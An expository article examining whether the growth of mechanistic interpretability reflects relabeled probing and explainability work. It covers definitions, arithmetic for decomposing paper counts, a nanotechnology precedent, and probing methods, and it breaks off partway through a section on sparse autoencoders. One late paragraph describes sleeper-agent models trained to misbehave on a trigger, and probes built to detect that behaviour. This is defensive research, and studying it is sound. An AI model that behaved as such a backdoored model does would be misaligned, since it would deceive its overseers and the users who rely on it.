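# How much of the growth of mechanistic interpretability is relabeled probing and explainability research

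## The mechanistic label and the research that came before it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained AI models produce their outputs. The name originally meant reverse-engineering the algorithms inside a neural network, the type of program behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Many researchers now use it for almost any study of a network's internals.

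The numbers of papers, submissions and researchers in mechanistic interpretability have risen steeply since 2022. But researchers had already been studying the insides of neural networks under other names for years, and some of them have since adopted the newer name. The rise could therefore include research that would have happened anyway.

### Studying a model's internals

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights, learned during training, determine how strongly each unit (or "neuron") affects the units in the next layer. Its activations are the values the units take on while the network processes a particular input, such as an image or a sentence. Together, the weights and activations make up the model's internals. Researchers can read all of these numbers but have no guide to what they represent. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata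 and colleagues (2021) compared the problem to reverse-engineering a large computer program from its compiled code. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the program's instructions, and the researcher has to find names for the values that pass between them.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with programs that handle text, were studying models' internals by 2016. One common tool was the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the activations contain that information, although the model may not use it.

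Much of this research came to focus on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and was nicknamed BERTology. Researchers probed BERT layer by layer and also examined its attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. They found links between attention and grammar. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term and the communities around it, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that many early probing papers located local features of the text in a model's lower layers, much as earlier studies had done for vision models.

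Saliency maps come from computer vision. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected a network's classification of an image. The usual method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows which parts of the image mattered, but little about how the network used them.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the broad field that explains AI systems' decisions, often by showing which inputs mattered. Saliency maps are among its best-known products. The overview of *Foundations of Interpretability*, a 2026 workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, dates the wider effort to the expert systems of the 1980s. Inherently interpretable models followed in the 2000s, and mechanistic interpretability came more recently.

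In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish researchers who develop saliency maps and similar methods, who want to know why a model made one particular decision, from mechanistic researchers, who want to know how a model solves a whole class of problems.

### From vision circuits to language models

Chris Olah, who had started an interpretability team at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* between March 2020 and April 2021. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth serious investigation.

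Their main subject was InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team traced the weights leading into a neuron in its middle layers that responds to cars, and found that it draws on window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. They called a group of connected features like this a circuit, and argued that one can read meaningful algorithms from the weights. They also held that such findings are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

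Some researchers were already using the word "mechanistic". In June 2018, Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI published a blog post on "mechanistic transparency", which the center announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). *Zoom In* does not use the name "mechanistic interpretability", but its credits describe Olah's first attempts, in 2018, to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

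Olah explained the name "mechanistic interpretability" in two 2024 social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce. Olah wanted to set the circuits research apart from other work of around 2018, "notably saliency maps", which many colleagues at Google Brain distrusted. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague said that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah thought a new name might persuade such skeptics to take a second look. Their distrust had some basis, since even an untrained model can produce visually compelling explanations, as IPAM's overview points out.

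The name was originally meant as a contrast with saliency maps, not with probing or BERTology. Those belonged to natural language processing (NLP), a field that machine learning researchers seldom read at the time. Saphra found that in the proceedings of ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main NLP conferences.

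By December 2021, several members of the Circuits team had moved to the AI company Anthropic. That month, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the team's approach to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They studied toy models with at most two layers and found attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, which they called induction heads. They also defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer a transformer's detailed computations, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this as the first explicit definition of the term. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah extended the comparison with programs by likening the network's architecture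 to the machine on which the program runs.

An academic community was already working on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, presented in a 2024 talk, dates the first BlackboxNLP workshop, a meeting on the analysis of neural networks for text, to November 2018. In July 2020 ACL, the main NLP conference, opened a track for interpretability and analysis. Elhage and colleagues knew this literature and recommended a review of BERTology. They said that probing was probably the largest strand of BERTology, and that their own work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mostly in its goals. They wanted to explain the computation end to end, whereas the earlier papers had described attention patterns. They also declared a focus on "mechanistic over top-down probing approaches", so at the end of 2021 leading users of the new name still placed probing outside it.

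How new the research was depends on the field it is compared with. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach novel within computer vision, but a direct continuation of existing research once it reached language models. Both had published in NLP interpretability before the mechanistic researchers arrived, so they are hardly neutral. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, gives a similar account. It reports that NLP researchers accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" established methods, and that the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight.

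Histories from the Anthropic side have a different focus. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic program for opening the black box, but acknowledges that his experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colors his view. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular guides to the field often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relies on these guides could easily conclude that there was no earlier research and that the field has grown from nothing since then.

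### Four senses of the term

By 2024 usage had spread so far that Saphra and Wiegreffe could separate four senses of "mechanistic interpretability".

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a model. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables in a system (the causes) into others (the effects), and in this case the function must involve the model's intermediate representations. Research on induction heads meets this definition. When a model reads "ABABA", some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the letter that came after it, which explains how the model can predict "B". The definition excludes behavioral tests, which use only inputs and outputs, and findings that an activation correlates with a property of the text.

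The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow sense to this one may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts.

In the narrow cultural sense, work is mechanistic if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, which grew up largely among researchers worried about the risks of advanced AI. For their history, Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by lead author. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead author entered the field through this community or the associated AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead author has close ties to the interpretability researchers around ACL. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, came close to this sense in a 2022 guide that avoided a strict technical definition and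 described the field as one that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

In the broad cultural sense, finally, the term covers all interpretability research in AI, especially research on language models.

The same study can be mechanistic in two of these senses and not in the other two. In a hypothetical example, a doctoral student in a computational linguistics group trains a probe on a language model's activations. The probe separates singular from plural subjects with high accuracy, and the student presents the result at an NLP workshop. The study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it describes a model's internals, and in the broad cultural sense because it is interpretability research. It fails the narrow technical test because the student has shown only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. It fails the narrow cultural test because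 the student works in computational linguistics.

Suppose the student then erases the singular-plural information from the activations, and the model begins to choose the wrong verb forms. The study now makes a causal claim, so it passes the narrow technical test, though some researchers would still ask for the complete path from input to output. Suppose instead that someone who came to the field through an AI safety program runs the original probing experiment, without the erasure. That version passes the narrow cultural test, although the science is the same.

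| Sense | Probe only, by an NLP student | Probe and causal test, by an NLP student | Probe only, by a researcher from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers still draw the boundary of mechanistic interpretability in different places. Sharkey and colleagues say they use the term in a technical sense, for work on the mechanisms that let a network generalize, and they include some uses of probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, assigns probes to the broader NLP and representation-learning communities, as methods that may complement mechanistic analysis or substitute for it. The student's paper could therefore belong to the field under one review's definition but not the other's.

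The organizers of the field's workshops have loosened their definition of the subject. The 2024 definition, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, still centered on reverse-engineering algorithms. A year later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". For the 2026 edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, defined the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which need not involve internals. Olah had already said in 2024 that "mechanistic interpretability" had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". Ayonrinde and Jaburi are among those who want a tighter definition, and they would require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the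 community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

### Relabeling, migration and entry

When a term broadens like this, the number of papers under it can rise even if people aren't doing more research.

Relabeling means that researchers give a new name to the kind of work they were already doing. If a group ran a probing experiment in 2019 under the name BERTology and now publishes the same sort of experiment as mechanistic interpretability, it has relabeled its work. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP interpretability researchers began to use the term to signal their engagement with the newer community, but they give no count.

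Migration means that existing researchers change both the kind of work they do and the name they use for it. Someone who spent years on saliency maps for image classifiers and now traces circuits in language models has migrated. The Circuits team's move from images to text was similar, except that the team kept its name.

Entry means new people joining interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe single out the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) program, a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning.

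It can be hard to tell whether researchers have relabeled their work or moved to a different kind of work, because the answer depends on what "mechanistic" means. A researcher who adds a causal test to an old probing design has taken up a different kind of work if the word implies causal mechanisms, but has only adopted a new name if it covers any study of a model's internals.

The difference between relabeling, migration and entry matters when measuring how much the research has grown. Relabeling doesn't change the amount of research on model internals. Migration moves existing effort from one kind of work to another, and entry brings in people who were not doing interpretability research before. All three add papers that carry the name, so any one or any mix of them could produce a rising count of mechanistic interpretability papers.

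## How a growth figure mixes new work with wider use of a name

Many growth figures for mechanistic interpretability are label-based counts: someone has counted the papers that use the term, or that appear at a venue named after it. The result depends on how many papers study model internals, and also on the adoption share, the fraction of those papers whose authors call them mechanistic. It may include some false matches as well. These are papers that contain the term but do not study a model's internals, perhaps because they mention mechanistic interpretability only as a topic for future research. As a formula:

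*labeled papers = (papers on model internals × adoption share) + false matches*

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that a search for the mechanistic label returns no false matches. In one year, researchers publish 200 papers on model internals and 10% carry the label, so the search finds 20. Some years later, researchers publish 400 such papers and 50% carry the label, so the same search finds 200.

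The number of papers using the label has grown tenfold, but the amount of research has only doubled. The other factor of five comes from the share of papers that use the label, which rose from 10% to 50%.

The 180 additional labeled papers are harder to divide between the two causes. If the amount of research had doubled while the adoption share stayed at 10%, the search would have found 40 papers, 20 more than before. If the adoption share had risen to 50% while the research stayed at 200 papers, it would have found 100, 80 more than before. Together, these effects account for 100 of the additional papers. The other 80 appear in the count only because the amount of research and the adoption share both rose.

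| Part of the increase | Calculation | Labeled papers |
|---|---|---|
| More research alone | 200 extra papers × 10% | 20 |
| Wider adoption alone | 200 original papers × 40 percentage points | 80 |
| Both together | 200 extra papers × 40 percentage points | 80 |
| Total | | 180 |

Adoption of the name accounts for 44% of the increase if we count the joint effect of adoption and research growth as research, and 89% if we count it as adoption.

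Social scientists often have to split a change between two causes. A popular method changes one factor first and then the other. Naszodi (2021) points out in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* that this method assigns the whole joint part, which arises only when both factors change, to one factor, and that the assumed order determines which one. Naszodi prefers to report the joint part separately, especially when nobody knows which factor changed first, and compares it to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water.

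The choice of where to count the joint part can reverse a conclusion. Naszodi studied changes in the share of couples whose partners have the same level of education, and separated the effect of people's preferences from the effect of who was available to marry. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, moving the joint part into the effect of preferences changed that effect from negative to positive. For the United States and Portugal, the choice made little difference.

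Some researchers divide the joint part equally. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a labor-market study, reports its results both with a separate joint part and with an equal split. In the invented example, an equal split would attribute 120 of the 180 papers, or 67%, to adoption. Such a percentage means little unless its author also explains how the joint part was handled, but the growth factors of two and five don't need that explanation.

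False matches can also inflate the growth figure. If the later search had returned 40 more papers that mention the term only in passing, the count would have been 240 and the growth twelvefold, with no further change in the research or the term's adoption.

Adoption can explain only a limited amount of growth, because the adoption share cannot exceed 100%. If the share starts at 10%, wider adoption can multiply the count by ten at most, so a thirtyfold rise with no false matches would mean that the amount of research had at least tripled. But if the share starts at 2%, adoption alone could produce a fiftyfold rise. A growth figure is therefore much more informative with an estimate of the adoption share in the first year.

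### Why wider adoption is not all relabeling

The adoption share rises when established researchers rename their work, but also when newcomers use the newer name from the start, which is not relabeling.

In the invented example, suppose the established researchers still write 200 papers a year and newcomers write the other 200. At least three histories then lead to the same total of 400 papers, 200 of them labeled.

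| History | Labeled papers by established researchers (out of 200) | Labeled papers by newcomers (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers bring the name | 20 | 180 |
| Both groups use it equally | 100 | 100 |
| Only established researchers use it | 200 | 0 |

If newcomers write all 180 additional labeled papers, established researchers label exactly as many papers as before, and the adoption share still rises from 10% to 50%. If established researchers write all 180, some of them may have moved into the field rather than relabeled their existing work. The totals are therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 180 relabeled papers.

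### Four tests for relabeling

Researchers can look for relabeling by checking whether older labels, such as "probing" and "BERTology", decline as the newer one rises. Shares are better than counts for this test because growth in the whole field can hide the decline. In the invented example, the papers without the mechanistic label rise from 180 to 200, although their share falls from 90% to 50%. The test misses relabeling when authors add the newer name and keep the older one, as in a paper with "mechanistic" in its title and "probing" in its abstract. It can also suggest relabeling where there was none, because "BERTology" would have become rarer anyway once researchers moved on from BERT to newer models.

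A more direct test is to check whether the people who wrote labeled papers had published similar work before. Of the four tests, only this one can distinguish between the histories in the table above, since the other three use totals or texts that could be the same in each history. But whether earlier work counts as similar depends on how broadly one defines mechanistic interpretability. Doctoral students are also hard to classify, because a student publishing a first paper may have a supervisor whose group has run probing experiments for ten years. Publication records also don't show whether a newcomer would have done the same research under an older name.

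One can also compare the growth of a name with the growth of the methods behind it. This requires a content-based count, which selects papers by what they study or do, regardless of label, such as every paper that trains a probe on a model's activations. If papers that use the relevant methods double while labeled papers increase tenfold, most of the difference must come from adoption or false matches. However, a fixed list of methods leaves out those invented later, so it underestimates new work. Searching for methods by name is unreliable too, because the names change and "probe" has other meanings. A count by method can also rise without more interpretability research if researchers in other fields start to use probes as a routine tool.

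The last test applies when a person or a language model sorts papers by content. The word "mechanistic" in an abstract may influence the classification. Researchers can check this by deleting the label, having the same classifier sort the papers again, and comparing the results. If many papers leave the category, the original count depended partly on the name. But other words, such as "circuit", may still reveal which community a paper comes from, and a language model may recognize a paper from its training data. If a paper stays in the category, this suggests that it does study model internals, but its authors could have been publishing the same kind of study for years, so the test is better at detecting false matches than relabeling.

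### Nanotechnology as a precedent

Nanotechnology went through a similar expansion, and social scientists studied it as it happened. Its most widely adopted definition is the control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Chemists, physicists and materials scientists were working at this scale before the name became popular.

Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted scientific papers with the prefix "nano" in their titles. The number rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. They thought the rise "almost certainly" came partly from scientists relabeling their work to benefit from a funding fashion. They also credited the extra money and technical advances that had made new kinds of research possible. They did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

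The jump between 1990 and 1991 is the most suspicious part of the series. The US National Science Foundation began its first program devoted to the nanoscale in 1991, with about $6 million, and Bennett and Sarewitz link the jump to federal funders' growing interest. Laboratories can hardly quadruple their research in a year, so the jump may reflect changes in how they titled their papers. A change in the database's coverage could also explain it, so the jump alone does not prove relabeling.

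Funding increased much further after the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The initiative's funding grew from $270 million at the start to $961 million by 2004. According to Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, scientists then emphasized nanotechnology more in their funding proposals, and research institutes added the word to their names. Rip and Voß use "umbrella term" to mean a label that links many research areas to a promise that attracts policymakers and funders. Olah later used the same phrase for "mechanistic interpretability".

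Nanotechnology also acquired a longer history, as popular accounts of it now include two Nobel Prizes, the 1986 physics prize for the scanning tunneling microscope and the 1996 chemistry prize for fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. According to Rip and Voß, people first valued both discoveries in their own right and only later used them as arguments for nanotechnology. A count of earlier work can therefore include research by people who did not think of it as part of the field.

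Some of the growth may still have been new work. A writer in Slate (2016) reported that some scientists privately called nanotechnology a convenient label for what they had been doing for years, but the writer also credited the investment with major discoveries and products. Rip and Voß expected the new journals and institutes to outlast the hype. In such a case, a popular label attracts money that pays for research nobody would otherwise have done. The arithmetic in the invented example can separate new work from wider use of the name, but it cannot show whether one caused the other.

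Toxicologists are a borderline case. *Toxicology as a nanoscience?* describes how they gradually entered the field, using methods and knowledge from their work on ultrafine particles, and quotes the statement "we have always been nano". They applied their existing methods to newly made materials, so their move could count as either relabeling or migration.

#### How firms used the name

The clearest evidence of a gap between name and content comes from companies. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013), in *Hedging Your Bets*, interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006. They also examined the firms' websites, press releases, patents and annual reports, and found that 31 of the 51 firms had technology that worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometers.

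Just over a third of the executives claimed the nanotechnology label for their firms, and a quarter rejected it. Almost 40% hedged, using the label in some situations and avoiding it in others. Among executives whose firms had the technology, 46% claimed the label. Among those whose firms did not, 25% claimed it and another 46% hedged.

The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a firm's technology and its executive's use of the label. But with only 59 executives, a difference as large as 46% versus 25% can fail to reach significance even if it is real. It is therefore safer to conclude that the label was a poor guide to the technology than that the two were unrelated. The sample also excluded firms that had the technology but no association with the name, so it can't be used to estimate how much nanotechnology went unlabeled.

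One chief executive said their firm had made the same kinds of products for 50 years. It had called itself a materials company, then adopted the nanotechnology label when nanotechnology emerged as a separate field. Another executive used their firm's full name, which contained "Nano", with some audiences and only its initials with others. Researchers can likewise present the same experiment as mechanistic interpretability at one venue and as probing at another, so the adoption share may depend on which venue someone counts.

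Directories were even less reliable than the executives. Granqvist and colleagues cite Woolley's earlier finding that only 298 (18%) of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories had nanotechnology capabilities.

#### How researchers searched for nanotechnology papers

Scientists measuring nanotechnology research had to account for papers that used the name loosely and for papers that described such work without using the name. *Refining Search Terms for Nanotechnology* (Porter, Youtie and colleagues, 2006) began by comparing two existing searches. Each found about 45,000 papers for a single year, but almost 30% of the papers in each were missing from the other, so the searches agreed on the size of the field but not on which papers belonged to it.

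Porter and colleagues drew up a broader list of search terms and sent it to about 75 nanoscientists, 19 of whom gave substantive replies. They also considered an approach similar to the test of authors' earlier work: starting from a core set of papers and adding other papers by the same authors, including those without "nano" terms. They decided against it because it would have taken too much time and money.

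Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) later expanded the search to nine parts in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*. One part looked for any word beginning with "nano". Others looked for materials, instruments and phenomena, such as graphene or quantum dots, and accepted ambiguous terms only when they appeared with words such as "film" or "quantum". The whole search found about 2.3 million records from 1991 to 2017, before the team removed duplicates and false matches. The "nano" words alone found about 1.5 million of them. The database's own category for nanotechnology journals found fewer than 0.5 million.

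A count by name would thus have missed about a third of what this team regarded as nanotechnology, and a count by venue would have missed more than three-quarters. Loose use of a name can inflate a count, but the count also misses work by researchers who never adopt the name. The name search also wrongly matched the chemical formula NaNO2 (sodium nitrite) and mentions of *Nanook of the North*. The totals for 1991 to 2017 do not show how the adoption share changed over time, which would require the same comparison for each year.

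Searching by content still required judgment. To decide whether to add a term, Wang and colleagues typically read 20 abstracts that contained it and estimated how many were about nanotechnology. They left out "atomic layer deposition", which would have added 8,889 records that the "nano" search had missed, because only 2 of the 20 sampled abstracts seemed relevant. One member of the team, who had long tracked the field but was not a nanotechnology researcher, made most of these judgments. Someone who drew the field's boundary differently could have produced a noticeably different total.

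A list of search terms also goes out of date. *Capturing new developments in an emerging technology* added newer keywords and applied the revised search to 20 years of publications, so that the same definition covered early and late papers. The revised search improved only incrementally on the original. Still, applying one list to every year is fairer than comparing an old list's count for one year with a new list's count for another.

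*Nanotechnology Publications and Patents*, a review of this literature, found that four search strategies produced very similar top-ten lists of subject areas, countries and institutions. But the searches could still disagree about growth, because a ranking can stay the same while the total doubles. Wang and colleagues warn that trends over time may be distorted because the database covers more journals than it used to. Its nanotechnology category alone grew from 27 journals in 2005 to 92 in 2017, which would raise a count of papers in that category even if each journal published no more than before.

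## Probing classifiers

Probing is the clearest case of a method that researchers used for years before it was labeled mechanistic. Its basic procedure has hardly changed since 2016.

### How a probe works

To probe a language model for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher collects and labels a few thousand sentences, runs the model on each one, and stores the activations of one layer alongside the label. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the stored activations, leaving the model unchanged, and tests the classifier on sentences that were not in the training set. If the classifier does much better than always guessing the more common label, the layer contains the information. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where this information is easiest to read.

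The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

*ŷ = g(Wh + b)*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns during training, and *g* converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, and training has produced the weights 2 and −1 and the offset −0.5. A sentence with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a score of 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which the logistic function, the usual choice for *g*, converts into a 75% probability that the subject is plural. A sentence with activations of 0.1 and 0.8 scores −1.1, which gives 25%. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of units, so it can find patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

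### Information that is present but unused

A high score doesn't prove that the model's later layers use the information. It can also be misleading about the activations themselves, because a powerful probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that still identify each word. For example, the probe might memorize that "dogs" is plural.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorizing. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. They also built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and using that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. A probe can learn such labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a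 probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the large nonlinear probe was nearly as good at predicting random labels, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0).

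Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position in the reasoning. All 50 probes in its main analysis outperform their controls.

A control task can rule out memorization, but it can't show that the model uses the information. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the information and watched what happened. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe could do at most one point better than guessing the most common label. For a single direction *w*, the removal is:

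*h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w*

They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. If BERT's accuracy fell, it had probably needed the deleted information. Because any deletion can lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
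|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Whether the word starts a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

A probe could detect with 85% accuracy where phrases start from the activations, but deleting that information did not harm BERT's predictions. The predictions clearly did depend on part of speech. The evidence that they depended on grammatical relations is weaker than the drop to 7% suggests, because Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

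Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy showed no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six is a small number for such a test. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in these experiments. With the word hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%. Unchanged accuracy is not conclusive either, because a model may hold the same information elsewhere, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

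Agarwal, Jian and colleagues later found similar evidence in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They probed 32 language models for syntax, and the probing results did not predict how well the models did on tests of English grammar.

### From auxiliary prediction to mechanistic method

The method had several names before anyone called it mechanistic. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) used it to study which properties of a sentence its embedding preserves, an embedding being the list of numbers a model produces to represent the sentence. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe" and found that the categories were easier to separate in deeper layers. Other researchers called the method "diagnostic classification", so a search for "probe" could miss some of the earliest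 work.

By 2023, probing had appeared in research with explicitly mechanistic aims. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced what they called sparse probing, which restricts a linear probe to at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the method is a search for a single neuron that indicates a feature of the text. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

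One of the neurons they found responded to French text. When they fixed its activation at zero, the smallest model's prediction error on French rose by 8%, while its error on other text barely changed. In the largest model, doing the same to a single neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. They also found cases of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For instance, no single neuron reliably identified the phrase "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations did so almost perfectly.

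Sparse probing was partly new. NLP researchers had already used probe weights to pick out important neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues cite this work. They added a method that provably finds the best set of *k* neurons when *k* is small, and used it to study superposition, which they saw as perhaps the main obstacle to mechanistic interpretability. They called probing itself "a standard technique", linked it to BERTology, and said their version had many of the same weaknesses. In their literature review, they discuss probing and mechanistic interpretability under separate headings and describe mechanistic interpretability as their philosophical motivation.

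Later surveys distinguished less sharply between probing and mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* lists sparse probing among the field's milestones and says that probing, which long predates the field, is "now often classified as a mechanistic method". *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls probes "one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability", but it defines the field as requiring causal interventions and says that probing alone does not qualify. The deletion experiments of 2020 were mechanistic by that definition, although the paper reporting them never uses the word in its title or abstract.

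### An early and a recent paper compared

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan et al., 2025) trains probes for parts of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did in 2019.

| | Hewitt and Liang | Tehenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a probe's accuracy reflect the model's activations or the probe's own learning? | Which linguistic properties do the activations contain, and which survive in the sentence embedding? |
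| Models | ELMo | Three models that produce sentence embeddings |
| Probing method | Linear and nonlinear probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations | Linear and nonlinear probes for parts of speech, grammatical relations and word position |
| Controls | Random labels that stay fixed for each word | Shuffled inputs and random predictions |
| Further analysis | Ways to make probes more selective | Splitting activations into a small set of reusable components |
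| Self-description | Study of how to design and interpret probes | First step toward mechanistic interpretability of sentence embeddings |

The probing step repeats the earlier experiment on newer models. Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes identified parts of speech with up to 89% accuracy and nonlinear probes with up to 94%, and concluded that the models encode most of this information linearly. Their controls are weaker than the ones Hewitt and Liang used in 2019. Tehenan and colleagues shuffled the inputs, which breaks the link between words and labels and leaves a probe nothing consistent to memorize. Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps that link, so it tests directly for memorization. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hewitt and Liang were writing about controls and their standards were unusually high for the time.

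Tehenan and colleagues did their new work after the probing. They used supervised dictionary learning, which rebuilds each word's activations from a few components out of a shared set and trains those components to predict grammatical labels. In a set of 64 components, one responded mainly to adjectives and another often responded to numerals. They then studied which components persist when a model averages its word activations into a sentence embedding. Dictionary learning is an older technique too, but this analysis goes well beyond a probe's accuracy score. Tehenan and colleagues also cite the earlier probing literature and use the mechanistic name mainly for the decomposition, so they were not presenting an old method as new.

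The probing experiment is thus old work under a newer label, though the later paper adds the decomposition. The two papers share no authors, so the new label doesn't necessarily mean that any researcher relabeled their own work.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which has "mechanistic interpretability" in its subtitle, similarly combines old and new work. It trains linear probes to recover the number at each position in a short sequence, and the subject, verb and object of a sentence. These tasks are close to those studied in probing research in 2016. Its new contribution is constructing such probes from a mathematical theory of how models combine words with their roles, without training them on examples.

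An unchanged method can also serve new research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues compared a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference to build a linear detector that separated triggered from normal behavior almost perfectly, although they had no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior to build it from. NLP researchers in 2016 had no such models to study, so it is accurate to count this experiment as growth in research, even though the mathematics of the probe is old.

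### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Sparse autoencoders are among the best-known newer tools of mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It doesn't need labeled examples. Researchers hope its features correspond to concepts people can understand. If they do, a probe trained on the features should have an advantage over one trained on raw activations.

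Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the standard linear probe. They used 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and ran most of the experiments on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data avoids the bias of trying many autoencoders and reporting the one with the best test score.

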